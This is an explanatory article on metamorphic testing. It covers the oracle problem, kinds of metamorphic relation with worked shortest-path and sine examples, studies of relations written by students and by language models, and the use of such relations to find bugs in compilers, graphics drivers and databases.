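# Metamorphic testing of machine learning systems

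## Checking answers against each other when no correct answer is known

Metamorphic testing is a method for finding errors in a program when nobody knows what its output should be. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way correct outputs must be. For example, a route planner should give the same shortest distance from Leeds to York as from York to Leeds if every road runs in both directions. If the two distances differ, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true distance.

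T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998. IEEE, ISO and IEC added it to their joint software-testing standards in 2022 (Li, Yang and colleagues, *NOETHER*, 2026). Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists Meta, NASA and Google among its users and sees a growing need for it in software built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Confidence in such software can require tests on millions of inputs, and few organisations can pay people to write the correct answer for each.

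### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether the program's output for that input is correct. An oracle can be a list of correct answers, a formal specification or a person who knows the subject. The ground truth is the correct answer itself, whether or not anyone knows it. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) treats ground truth as an idealised oracle that is always right but can be consulted only in trivial cases.

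The oracle problem arises when no test oracle exists or using one is impractical. Finding the shortest path through a large network is a standard example. A tester could list every path between two points and compare their lengths, but Chen, Kuo and colleagues note in their 2018 survey, *Metamorphic Testing*, that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of points. Compilers, numerical integration and the large-number arithmetic used in cryptography present the same problem. Elaine Weyuker, who called such programs "non-testable" in 1982, pointed out that people write many programs to learn an answer they do not have.

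Without an oracle, most other advances in testing lose their value. A test generator may well produce an input on which the program fails, but unless the program crashes, nobody will notice. Testers have some partial solutions. They can run the program on inputs with well-known answers, such as the sine of 0 or of a right angle, but the program may still fail on other inputs. They can commission a second, independent program and compare outputs, which means paying for the software twice. They can also ask people to judge the outputs, but this is slow, and for open-ended text the judges may disagree about what counts as correct.

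### The proposal of 1998

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) argued that testers were wasting useful inputs by studying those that exposed an error and setting aside those on which the program seemed to work. They proposed that testers assume the program still contains a fault even when its output looks correct, and use that input and output to build the next test.

One example is a program that looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6. Its neighbours 18 and 40 must then be at positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither. An error in one line makes it skip an entry each time it moves to the upper half of the list. The search for 25 skipped only 18, so it still returned the right answer.

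In that example a tester could have checked each answer by looking at the list. In the same report's shortest-path example, a tester cannot check the answer this way. The program takes a graph (a set of points joined by connections of various lengths), a start and a destination, and returns the shortest path and its length. Chen and his co-authors observed that if the connections have no direction, swapping the start and the destination must not change the shortest length.

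Comparing the shortest path lengths between two points in both directions can reveal a common programming fault. A shortest-path program records the best distance found so far to each point. When it finds another route to a point, it should keep the smaller of the old and new distances, but the faulty program always records the new one. Suppose three points are joined by two-way connections, with length 1 between A and B, 10 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. The shortest path from A to C is the direct one, of length 3. The faulty program starts at A and records 1 for B and 3 for C. It then moves to B, the nearest point, finds a route to C of length 1 + 10 = 11, and overwrites the 3, so it returns 11. In the other direction, it starts at C, records 3 for A and 10 for B, moves to A, and stops there with the correct answer of 3. The two lengths should be equal, so the difference shows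 that the program is faulty. This comparison would be just as easy in a graph of ten thousand points, where nobody could see the right answer at a glance.

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a source input, here the graph with start A and destination C. It can come from an existing test suite or from a random generator.
2. Run the program on it and store the output, 11.
3. Apply the transformation, here the swap of start and destination, to obtain the follow-up input.
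4. Run the program on the follow-up input, which gives 3.
5. Compare the outputs. Correct lengths would be equal and these are not, so the pair is a violation.

Only choosing the relation requires human thought. Once a tester has written it down, a program can generate source inputs and run every step of the test on each one. According to Terragni, one relation can therefore be used for millions of tests without any labelled answers.

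Metamorphic testing had precursors. The 1998 report cites Manuel Blum's program checkers, separate programs that verify each output as it is produced. If a checker rejects an output, the output is wrong, but an accepted output may still be wrong. The checker stops there, whereas metamorphic testing goes on to construct further inputs. Testers of numerical software had also used identities, for instance by splitting a number x into x₁ + x₂ and checking that a program P satisfies P(x) = P(x₁) + P(x₂). *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) describes the 1998 method as a generalisation of such checks from identities to relations of any type.

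### Definition and kinds of relation

Let f be the function that the program is supposed to compute and P the program itself. A metamorphic relation, or relation for short, consists of a condition Rᵢ on inputs and a condition Rₒ on outputs, such that for all inputs x₁ and x₂:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

In words, if the inputs are related by Rᵢ, their correct outputs must be related by Rₒ. For the shortest path, Rᵢ is "the same graph, with start and destination swapped" and Rₒ is "equal length". A tester derives this implication about f from knowledge of the task, without looking at the program. To run the test, the tester replaces f with P and checks whether the implication still holds. The definition extends to three or more inputs.

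Some facts about correct outputs are not relations in this sense. The sine of any real number lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 1.3 would prove a sine program wrong, but this check involves only one input. Running two different programs on the same input doesn't meet the definition either. Chen and colleagues exclude both cases in the 2018 survey, but they widen the definition to allow a follow-up input that depends on the source output as well as the source input.

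Most relations in use belong to one of four kinds. One kind, the invariance relation, requires the output to stay the same. Examples include swapping the end points and reordering simultaneous equations, which cannot change their solution. Invariance relations also apply to natural language, where a paraphrased question should receive the same answer.

A monotonicity relation requires the output to change in only one direction or stay the same. For example, adding a word to a search query should never increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, which satisfies the relation.

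In a complement relation, two outputs must combine to give a fixed value. If a program computes the exponential function eˣ, its outputs for a and −a must multiply to 1 for any a. Similarly, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.

Composition relations require the outputs for the parts of a problem to combine into the output for the whole. If the program returns a shortest path from A to B that passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the distance from A to B. The tester needs the source output to build the follow-up inputs, because C must be a point on the returned path. The 1998 report also contains this relation, which, unlike the swap, remains valid when the connections are one-way.

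Some metamorphic relations constrain the outputs more tightly than others. If the correct number of results for "metamorphic" were 4.2 million and the search engine reported 42,000, the monotonicity relation would still hold, since 42,000 is more than 8,380, so the test would miss the error. The shortest-path test requires two lengths to be equal, so it always catches the error when only one of them is wrong.

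### What a violation proves and what a pass leaves open

If the relation is valid and the program is correct on both inputs, so that P(x₁) = f(x₁) and P(x₂) = f(x₂), then the program's outputs must satisfy Rₒ, because the correct outputs do. The definition in *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) likewise requires that the relation hold whenever the program is correct on the inputs. So when the relation is valid but the outputs do not satisfy Rₒ, the program is wrong on at least one of the inputs.

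A violated relation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) describes a sine program that returns 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees and 0.8402 for 180 − 57.3 = 122.7 degrees. The two angles have the same sine, so at least one output must be wrong. A calculator shows that 0.8415 is correct, so the error is in the follow-up output. In the triangle example, the error was in the source output.

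The proof also depends on the relation being valid and on the tester applying it properly. Otherwise the tester may get a false positive, which is a violation found when the system made no error. In the shortest-path example, the relation is wrong if some connections are one-way, because the distance from A to C may then differ from the distance from C to A. A correct program can also fail if the tester compares the paths instead of their lengths, because two different paths may tie for shortest and the program may return a different one in each direction.

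In numerical programs, rounding can make two outputs that should be equal differ in, say, the twelfth decimal place, so the tester has to choose a tolerance below which differences are ignored. No tolerance prevents both missed faults and false alarms. The proof in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) shows that tightening the tolerance can only reduce the number of faulty programs that pass the test and can only increase the number of correct programs that it flags. Loosening the tolerance has the opposite effect.

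Every correct program satisfies a valid metamorphic relation, but some incorrect programs do too, so a pass proves much less than a violation. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct result and sound if it accepts only correct results. A valid relation therefore gives an oracle that is complete but not sound.

Some tests pass only because their inputs did not trigger the fault. The lookup program gave the correct answer for 25, and many pairs of inputs would not have revealed its fault. *GenMorph* (2023) adds that a single relation usually covers only some of the possible inputs, so it will almost inevitably miss some faults. Using more inputs and more relations helps with both limitations.

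Testing more inputs does not help against a consistent error, where a wrong answer passes the check because the related answers are wrong in a matching way. Suppose a program meant to find the shortest path instead finds the one with the fewest connections, whatever their length. In the triangle above, it goes directly from C to B and returns 10, although the path through A has a length of only 3 + 1 = 4. From B to C it takes the same path and returns 10 again, so the swap test passes. The test would pass for any number of pairs of points in an undirected graph, as long as only one path between each pair has the fewest connections.

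### Three wrong sine programs

The sine function shows how consistent errors arise, because its relations are exact and the effect of each error is easy to calculate. A tester who cannot look up sines can still check a program P against trigonometric identities. One is reflection, which requires that P(π − x) = P(x), where x is in radians.

Suppose that P returns 2 sin x, twice the correct value. Then P(π − x) = 2 sin(π − x) = 2 sin x = P(x). The error doubles both sides of the equality, so the program passes for every x. For example, it returns 1 instead of 0.5 at both 30 and 150 degrees.

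A complement relation can expose a sine program P that wrongly returns 2 sin x. Since sin(π/2 − x) = cos x, correct outputs satisfy P(x)² + P(π/2 − x)² = 1, but the faulty program gives 4 sin² x + 4 cos² x = 4. A reflection relation can't detect this fault because it still holds when every output is doubled.

If P instead returns −sin x, reflection still holds because the minus sign appears on both sides, and the sum of squares holds because squaring removes the sign. The relation P(−x) = −P(x), which checks that sine is an odd function, also misses the sign error, because P(−x) = −sin(−x) = sin x and −P(x) = sin x. The program therefore passes all three relations on every input, although its output is wrong except at multiples of π, where the sine is zero.

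The addition formula catches it:

P(x + y) = P(x)P(π/2 − y) + P(π/2 − x)P(y)

The faulty program gives −sin(x + y) on the left-hand side. On the right-hand side, each term is a product of two outputs, so the minus signs cancel and the sum is +sin(x + y). When x and y are both 30 degrees, the left-hand side is −0.866 and the right-hand side is +0.866. This formula exposes the fault that the others missed because reversing the sign of every output changes a single output but not a product of two. Checking one known value would also have exposed the fault, since the sine of a right angle is 1 and the program returns −1. But the value has to be well chosen, because at x = 0 the program returns the correct answer, 0.

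A program can satisfy the addition formula and still compute the sine incorrectly. One that returns sin 5x instead of sin x passes, because its output at π/2 − x, which stands in for cos x, is sin(5π/2 − 5x) = cos 5x, and sin 5x cos 5y + cos 5x sin 5y = sin(5x + 5y). The same program passes reflection, oddness and the sum of squares, and it returns the correct value at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. A monotonicity relation exposes the error, because sin x rises throughout the interval from 0 to 90 degrees, whereas sin 5x reaches 1 at 18 degrees and falls back to 0 at 36.

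| Check | P(x) = 2 sin x | P(x) = −sin x | P(x) = sin 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(π − x) = P(x) | passes | passes | passes |
| P(−x) = −P(x) | passes | passes | passes |
| P(x)² + P(π/2 − x)² = 1 | fails | passes | passes |
| Addition formula | fails | fails | passes |
| P(x) < P(y) for 0 ≤ x < y ≤ π/2 | passes | fails | fails |
| Known value P(π/2) = 1 | fails | fails | passes |

A metamorphic relation misses an error that transforms in the same way as the correct answer. A program therefore passes every possible invariance check if it gives equal outputs whenever the correct answers are equal, even if those outputs are wrong. All three faulty sine programs meet this condition (sin 5x is a polynomial in sin x), as does a program that returns 0 for every input.

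Metamorphic relations miss some faults systematically, and a tester can sometimes predict which ones. Li and colleagues did this for faults that preserve homogeneity, the property that multiplying the input by a number multiplies the output by the same number. They used the algebra of the task and a description of the faults to predict that certain relations would miss them, and the prediction held for the programs their theory covers.

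Metamorphic relations can expose faults that known answers miss, and known answers can make the result of a relation check more informative. Chen and colleagues report in the 2004 paper on a faulty sine program that returned the correct value at all five of the angles whose sines people commonly remember (0, 30, 45, 60 and 90 degrees). The researchers then used these angles as source inputs for ten relations, and half of the 50 checks ended in a violation. The sum of squares and the rule that sine repeats after a full turn held at all five angles, while a longer identity in three variables was violated at every one. Because the source outputs were known to be correct, the error behind each violation had to be in a follow-up output. A known answer can also make a pass more informative. If a tester knows that P(30°) = 0.5 is correct and finds that P(150°) is equal to it, then P(150°) is correct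 too, because the reflection relation establishes that the two angles have the same sine.

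## Who can write relations, and how many are needed

Trigonometry supplies plenty of identities to use as relations, but no single relation in the sine example exposed all three faulty programs. Most programs don't come with known identities, so a tester has to work out the relations from a description of the task. Metamorphic testing is practical only if ordinary testers can do that and a manageable number of relations catches most faults. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, tested both conditions on students who knew nothing about the method.

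### Ninety-nine relations from students

The participants were senior undergraduates and postgraduates in computing at four universities who had no practical experience of testing. They attended a three-hour session, half tutorial and half exercise, in which they practised looking for relations for the average, standard deviation and median of a set of numbers. Each student then worked alone on up to two of five Java programs, with ninety minutes per program to write down as many relations as possible.

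The programs solve standard problems. One finds the k points nearest to a given point, and another reduces a finite automaton (a simple state machine) to the fewest possible states. The multiple-knapsack program packs items with given weights and profits into several knapsacks of limited capacity. Another program multiplies sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, and the last chooses a few sets that together cover a larger one. A relation for matrix multiplication might be that doubling every entry of the first matrix must double every entry of the product.

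Students found between two and six valid relations per program on average. The trainers, who knew the specifications well, could usually spot an invalid relation in less than a minute. They discarded 11 distinct relations as invalid and kept 99.

### Measuring relations against an oracle

To measure what share of faults a relation catches, researchers need programs with known faults. They create these through mutation analysis, in which a tool makes many copies of a program and plants one small fault in each, for instance by changing a plus to a minus or "less than" to "less than or equal to". Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and a test that reveals the planted fault is said to kill the mutant. Liu and colleagues generated 4,733 mutants of the five programs.

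They compared the relations with two benchmarks, both based on the same 1,000 random inputs per program. The lower benchmark is random testing without an oracle, where the tester notices a fault only if the program crashes or never finishes. The upper benchmark is random testing with an oracle, for which the researchers used the unmutated program: any difference between its output and the mutant's counted as a detected fault. Their measure places a set of relations between the two:

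M = (n_relations − n_crash) / (n_oracle − n_crash)

Each n is the number of mutants detected. If crashes reveal 100 mutants, the oracle 600 and the relations 550, then M = 450/500 = 0.9. A score of 0 means the relations detected no more mutants than crashes alone, and a score of 1 means they detected as many as random testing with an oracle. Mutants that behave exactly like the original program do not lower the score, because no test can expose them, even with an oracle.

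Tests with relations also used at most 1,000 inputs, counting both source and follow-up inputs. Ten relations that each need one follow-up input per source input would therefore share only 90 source inputs. Because of this limit, a larger set of relations did not get extra runs of the program.

Of the 99 relations, 55 reached at least 0.5 when used alone, including 19 that reached 0.9 or more, but 14 stayed below 0.1. Together, all the relations for a program always came close to the oracle or beat it.

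| Program | Lines of code | Mutants | Valid relations | M, all relations together | Relations needed on average for M = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 153 | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Automaton minimisation | 929 | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Multiple knapsack | 808 | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Sparse matrix multiplication | 259 | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Set cover | 211 | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

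The relations that one student wrote for one program reached 0.9 in 30 of 51 cases and 0.5 in 48. One inexperienced author was therefore often enough, but not reliably. The pooled relations of four to seven students from the same university reached at least 0.95 for every program, and on average one to three students were enough to reach 0.9.

### Three faults nobody had planted

Before making any mutants, Liu and colleagues ran the relations on the five original programs, and two of the programs failed. One was the matrix program, which came from a technical report on numerical computing in Java. It stored a 1 at position 0 of an array instead of position 1. Of the 22 relations for this program, 17 exposed the fault, and nine of the ten students had written at least one of those 17.

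The knapsack program, from a published library of Java algorithms, contained two faults. One line added the items' weights instead of their profits, and 11 of the 27 relations exposed this fault. Another line read the wrong array entry and stored it in the wrong variable, which 19 relations exposed. Seven of the nine students caught the first fault, and all nine caught the second.

The researchers corrected all three faults before they began the mutation analysis. Three faults are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they are stronger evidence than three mutants would be, because nobody knew about them when the students wrote their relations.

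### Why a few relations can be enough

Sets of three to six arbitrarily chosen relations, at most a third of those available for each program, reached 0.9 on average. Some sets did much worse than others, and Liu and colleagues noticed that the weakest were made up of similar relations.

Similar relations can miss the same fault. Suppose that a program multiplies two square matrices in the wrong order and returns BA instead of AB. Doubling A still doubles the result and tripling A still triples it, so two relations about scaling both miss the fault, and a third would too. Another relation requires that swapping two rows of A swap the same two rows of the product. The faulty program generally violates this relation, because the rows of BA depend on the rows of B.

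To test the value of diversity, the researchers asked four people with experience of metamorphic testing to group similar relations together. These assessors disagreed considerably about what counts as similar. One sorted the 16 nearest-neighbour relations into four groups, and another sorted them into ten. The researchers then drew sets of relations, each from a different group, and compared them with random sets of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, the diverse sets killed significantly more mutants and varied significantly less from one set to the next.

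The evidence is stronger for steadier results than for a higher average. Across all assessors, the average improved significantly for only three of the five programs, while the variation fell for all five. The researchers published significance tests but not the size of the gain, so a tester cannot tell from the tests how much diversity helps. They recommend a small team with varied backgrounds over a larger team whose members think alike.

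They also offer an argument for why so few checks suffice. Suppose a program should compute one polynomial but computes a different one, both of degree at most 10. The two can agree on at most ten inputs. If there are a million possible inputs and the tester knows the correct output for one chosen at random, checking it exposes the fault with a probability of at least 99.999%.

The analogy with relations is loose, however, because a relation does not compare an output with its correct value. As the faulty sine programs showed, a program can be wrong and still satisfy a relation on every input. A few relations can replace an oracle only if they miss different errors.

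### How far the student result reaches

Each of the five programs had fewer than a thousand lines, a single function and a specification with little ambiguity. Liu and colleagues chose them so that students would already have the necessary knowledge. They expect a system with several functions to need more relations. The experiment offers no evidence about tasks that nobody can specify exactly, such as summarising a text.

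The trainers removed one in ten of the distinct relations that the students proposed. After the corrections, the unmutated programs satisfied every remaining relation, so when a mutant violated one, the planted fault had caused it. The count of detected faults is therefore trustworthy, but because the experiment excluded false positives, the scores do not measure how many alarms would be false in ordinary use.

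The relations scored above 1 on three programs, beating the upper benchmark, because their follow-up inputs triggered faults that the 1,000 random inputs did not. An oracle that checked the same inputs would have caught every fault that the relations caught, because each violation involves a wrong output. The result supports using relations to generate inputs, but they are no better than an oracle at detecting wrong outputs.

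Finally, the mutants contained small coding slips. A programmer who misunderstands the task may make a quite different kind of error, as in the path-finding program in the previous section, which minimised the number of connections instead of the distance. Such errors are more likely to be consistent across related inputs, and a tool that changes one operator at a time probably produces few of them.

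### Language models as authors

Since 2023, researchers have tried using language models to write relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In an early trial on nine systems, ChatGPT proposed some correct relations, including some for systems that nobody had tested metamorphically, but many of its proposals were vague or wrong. Zheng and colleagues expect that models will make relations easy to produce, and that checking their validity may become the new bottleneck.

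In *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, Shin, Pastore and colleagues used GPT-4 to derive relations from four technical documents about Siemens simulation software, 83 pages in all. The model picked out sentences about inputs and outputs, then rewrote them as 50 relations. Three Siemens practitioners gave 64 ratings of these relations. In 41 ratings they agreed that the relation captured a property worth testing, but in only 18 that it helped to identify the expected output. One practitioner found most of the relations correct and useful as reminders, but too generic to build tests from.

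One relation in the same paper is plausible but wrong. It requires that adding a filter to a search in an online shop reduce the number of results or make them match the filter more closely. If every result already matches the filter, a correct program returns the same list and breaks the relation. A weaker relation, that a filter must never add results, would be valid.

A relation written in words must also be turned into a program before anyone can run it. Shin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate ten existing relations for a web application into a specialised testing language, and 107 of the 136 resulting statements were correct. Three of the faulty ones left out the comparison between the source and follow-up outputs, so they checked nothing. *MR-Adopt* (2024) starts from tests that developers have already written. Such a test may contain a single pair of inputs, such as a date and the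 following day. A language model uses the pair to infer a general function that turns any source input into a follow-up input.

### Relations from code, filtered with mutants

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-Coupler*, had models write relations from the program's code. Their tool searches a Java class for pairs of methods that belong together, because they have similar names and data types, call the same functions or use the same stored data. It then asks a language model for a relation between the two. For a method that encrypts text and another that decrypts it, the model can propose that decrypting an encrypted text must return the original. (Two faulty methods that both left the text unchanged would pass.)

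The tool filters out invalid relations using mutants, which are copies of the program with a planted fault. A valid relation should hold more often on the original program than on a mutant. In one case, the model generated a relation stating that encrypting a text with the default alphabet and with a custom alphabet must give the same result. This held for 20% of the inputs on the original program but for all of them on a mutant that ignored the custom alphabet, so the tool discarded the relation.

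Xu and colleagues tried the tool on 100 methods from open-source projects. They counted a test as valid if it passed on the latest version of the project, which they assumed to be correct. With the best of four models, the tool produced at least one valid test for 98 methods. About 84% of all the tests it generated were valid, and 5.5% of those that ran properly were false alarms. Because a meaningless test can also pass, two people read one test for each method. They judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect, and found the other 3 too specialised to assess.

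Real bugs were harder for the tool to expose. Of 50 that human-written metamorphic tests had exposed, the tool exposed 22, while the same model without the search for related methods or the filter exposed 7. Many of the bugs the tool missed were in code for specialised business tasks, where a reader cannot tell from the method alone what it is supposed to do.

The filter makes the tool miss some bugs. Without it, the tool would have exposed 24, but the share of false alarms would have risen from 5.5% to 9.4%. If the original program is faulty, a valid relation may fail on both the original and the mutant, and the filter then cannot distinguish it from an invalid one.

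### Agents that run the whole loop

An agent is a language model that can run programs and act on the results, so it can carry out every step of the test. In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026) divide the work among several agents. One extracts requirements from the specification of a simulated oil cooler for a ship's engine. Others propose relations, correct them and turn them into input signals. Ordinary software then runs the simulation and compares the outputs. Under one relation, a higher engine load, with all other inputs unchanged, should eventually raise the oil temperature.

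A larger trial used property-based testing, in which a tester states a property that must hold for all valid inputs and a program searches for a counterexample. Metamorphic relations are one kind of property, but many others concern a single output. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) instructed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to read a Python module, propose properties that its code or documentation supports, and test them. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the program or the test was wrong, then reported a bug or revised the test.

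The agent examined 100 packages and filed 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of these, drawn at random from the 80% a model ranked highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be worth reporting to the developers. Their first, independent verdicts agreed only weakly (0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even experts found it hard to tell a bug from intended behaviour. A stricter ranking helped, as 18 of the 21 reports with the top score were valid. The researchers put the cost at about $10 per valid bug.

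One of the bugs broke a relation between inputs. A hash function, which computes a short code for a piece of data, should almost always return different codes for different data, but this one returned the same code for every list. Another report was a false positive. The agent had assumed that a function for the date of Easter must return a Sunday, and found years in which it did not. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because the dates belonged to a different calendar. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues conclude in a later account, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

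In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) moved beyond Python packages and ran the same agent with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, on ten large programs, including compilers and databases. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports by other people. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest await an answer. The low number of rejections applies only to the reports filed, not to every test that failed. The program's documentation stated the tested property in 78% of the tests, which may help explain why maintainers seldom disputed it. Only 41% of the tests compared an output with the output of another run or another program, so the study only partly supports the use of relations written by models.

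Bug reports from real software show how many alarms are genuine, but not how many bugs the agent missed. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug breaks a documented property. Models told to use property-based testing found between 42% and 83% of them. They would probably find a smaller share of ordinary bugs, many of which break no documented property.

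As with the students, several models together did better than any one alone. Jing and colleagues combined the results of eight models, each with two different prompts, and found 363 of the 365 bugs in at least two of three runs. This was almost 13 percentage points more than the best single model and prompt found. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, the best model exposed 22 of the 50 real bugs and all four models together exposed 28.

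## Compilers and databases

In the Python trials, sometimes only a package's maintainers could say which property was correct. For a compiler or a database system, the definition of the language it implements usually determines which properties are correct. Testers can derive relations from that definition, and they have used such relations to find hundreds of errors in programs already tested heavily by other methods.

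A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. It also optimises the program, for instance by moving a repeated calculation out of a loop. An error in an optimisation can cause a miscompilation, in which the compiler reports no problem but the translated program gives wrong results. Programmers rarely suspect the compiler, so they tend to look for the fault in their own code.

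### Changing code that never runs

Two programs that do the same thing should give the same output after compilation. To use this as a metamorphic relation, a tester needs pairs of such programs, but proving that two different programs agree on every input is hard. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) avoids the problem by requiring agreement only on the inputs used in the test. Programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

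Such pairs are easy to make. Consider this function:

```
int f(int x) {
    if (x > 100)
        x = x - 1;
    return 2 * x;
}
```

For the input 5, the condition is false, so the program skips the subtraction and returns 10. If a tester deletes the line `x = x - 1;` and recompiles the program, it must still return 10 for the input 5. The two versions can differ on other inputs. For 200, the original returns 398 and the shortened version returns 400. The compiler has to translate each version correctly for all inputs, because the user chooses the input only when the program runs. It may optimise the two versions differently, and a faulty optimisation can change the output for 5.

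The researchers' tool, Orion, first compiles a C program without optimisation, runs it, and records the output and the lines that ran. It then randomly deletes some of the statements that did not run, producing about eight variants of each program. Finally, it compiles every variant at five optimisation settings, for 32-bit and 64-bit processors, and compares each output with the recorded one.

One of the source programs came from the test suite of GCC, a C compiler. It passes ten values to a function that stops the program if any of them is wrong. All ten were right, so none of the function's ten stop commands ran, and Orion deleted five of them. This made the function short enough for Clang, a compiler built on the LLVM toolkit, to copy it into the code that called it. In the copied code, one optimisation combined several small values into a single larger read from memory, and another treated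 that read as invalid and left out the instructions that set the values. The original program did not expose this fault because its function was too long to copy.

In eleven months, Le and his co-authors filed 195 bug reports for GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 as separate bugs and had fixed 110 of them by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, 33 crashed it and 19 made it extremely slow. At least one of the bugs Orion exposed also affected ordinary users, who later found that it made GCC miscompile a video player.

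All but four of the reports came from variants of programs written by Csmith, a random program generator. Csmith had found about 40 wrong-code bugs in GCC over several years by comparing the results of different compilers. Orion found 46 more in GCC, even though none of its source programs exposed a bug before Orion changed them.

Later tools made larger changes. *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (Le and Sun, 2015) reports that Athena, which also inserts code, found 72 bugs in 19 months, all confirmed by developers. Hermes changes code that does run, while preserving its result. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, 2016) reports 168 confirmed bugs in 13 months. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) rewrote loops to trigger particular optimisations. Its preliminary experiments found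 three confirmed bugs in GCC and two in LLVM, one of which made a program stop when it should have run forever.

### Graphics drivers

A graphics driver contains a compiler for shaders, the small programs that a graphics processor runs to draw an image. Alastair Donaldson's group at Imperial College London developed GraphicsFuzz to test these compilers. The tool changes a shader in ways that should not affect the image, then compares the images produced by the original and changed shaders (VentureBeat, *Google acquires GraphicsFuzz for its mobile graphics card benchmarking*). If they differ, it undoes changes to narrow down the cause. On the Samsung Galaxy S9, it exposed a driver fault that allowed a malicious web page to restart the phone.

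GraphicsFuzz found security-critical defects in compilers from every major maker of graphics processors, according to Imperial's case study for REF 2021, a British assessment of university research. Google bought the company that the researchers had founded in 2018, and its team joined Google's Android graphics group. *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production* describes how Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson then turned the bugs they found into permanent tests for Vulkan, a graphics standard, so that drivers from any manufacturer can be checked for the same faults.

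### Splitting a query into three parts

Most databases use a query language called SQL. A logic bug makes a database return a wrong answer, such as one with a missing row, without an error message. Comparing its results with those of a second database often doesn't help, because each system has its own version of SQL. Cockroach Labs, the maker of CockroachDB, could not use PostgreSQL as an oracle for this reason, according to a quotation in Rigger's slides for a 2020 talk.

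Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, proposed a relation that needs only one database. In SQL, a condition can be true, false or null, where null means that the answer is unknown because a value is missing. Every row therefore belongs to exactly one of three groups. Their method, ternary logic partitioning, runs one query for each group and requires that the three results together equal the result of the query without the condition:

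Q = Q(p is true) ⊎ Q(p is false) ⊎ Q(p is null)

Here Q is the original query, p is a condition the tester may choose at random, and ⊎ combines the lists of rows without removing duplicates. This is a composition relation, like the one that adds the lengths of the two halves of a shortest path.

Suppose that a shop's table has five rows and the condition is "price > 10":

| Fruit | Price | price > 10 |
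|---|---|---|
| Pear | 4 | false |
| Plum | 12 | true |
| Fig | missing | null |
| Melon | 20 | true |
| Mango | 16 | true |

The first query should return the plum, melon and mango, the second the pear, and the third the fig. Suppose the database wrongly treats a missing price as zero, but only when it looks for rows where the condition is false. The second query then returns the fig as well as the pear. The three results contain six rows instead of five, which proves that the database made an error.

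The relation also works for calculations over many rows. The highest price in the table must equal the highest of the three groups' maxima. Averages cannot be combined directly, so the tester combines sums and counts. The rows where the condition is true have a sum of 48 and a count of 3, and the pear adds 4 to the sum and 1 to the count, so the average of the known prices must be 52/4 = 13. Averaging the two group averages, 16 and 4, would give 10 and cause a false alarm.

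One bug found this way involved 0.0 and −0.0, which are equal. One table contained 0.0 and another contained −0.0, so a query for rows with equal values should have returned the pair, but MySQL returned nothing. The query without a condition returned the pair, while the three partial queries together did not. In a more recent report to MySQL, the original query counted 25 rows and the three parts added up to 2,525.

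Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in widely used databases, and developers had fixed 125 by the time of publication. Only 77 were logic bugs. The others caused crashes or error messages, which a tester could have noticed without a metamorphic relation. By 2022, Rigger had found more than 450 bugs with SQLancer, a tool that combines this relation with others (Rigger, 2022).

### Newer relations for databases

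Researchers have since applied such tests to more databases and devised new relations. Zhong and Rigger (2025) built a version of SQLancer that adapts to different SQL dialects and used it to find 196 bugs in 18 systems. Developers fixed 180 of them.

Another relation replaces part of a query with its value. To list the fruit that costs more than the average, a query must first calculate the average. A tester can run that calculation separately, obtain 13, and write "price > 13" in the query instead. Both versions must return the melon and the mango. In *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, Zhang and Rigger (2025) used this relation to find 45 new bugs in five databases. Of these, 24 were logic bugs, and one had been in MySQL for 14 years.

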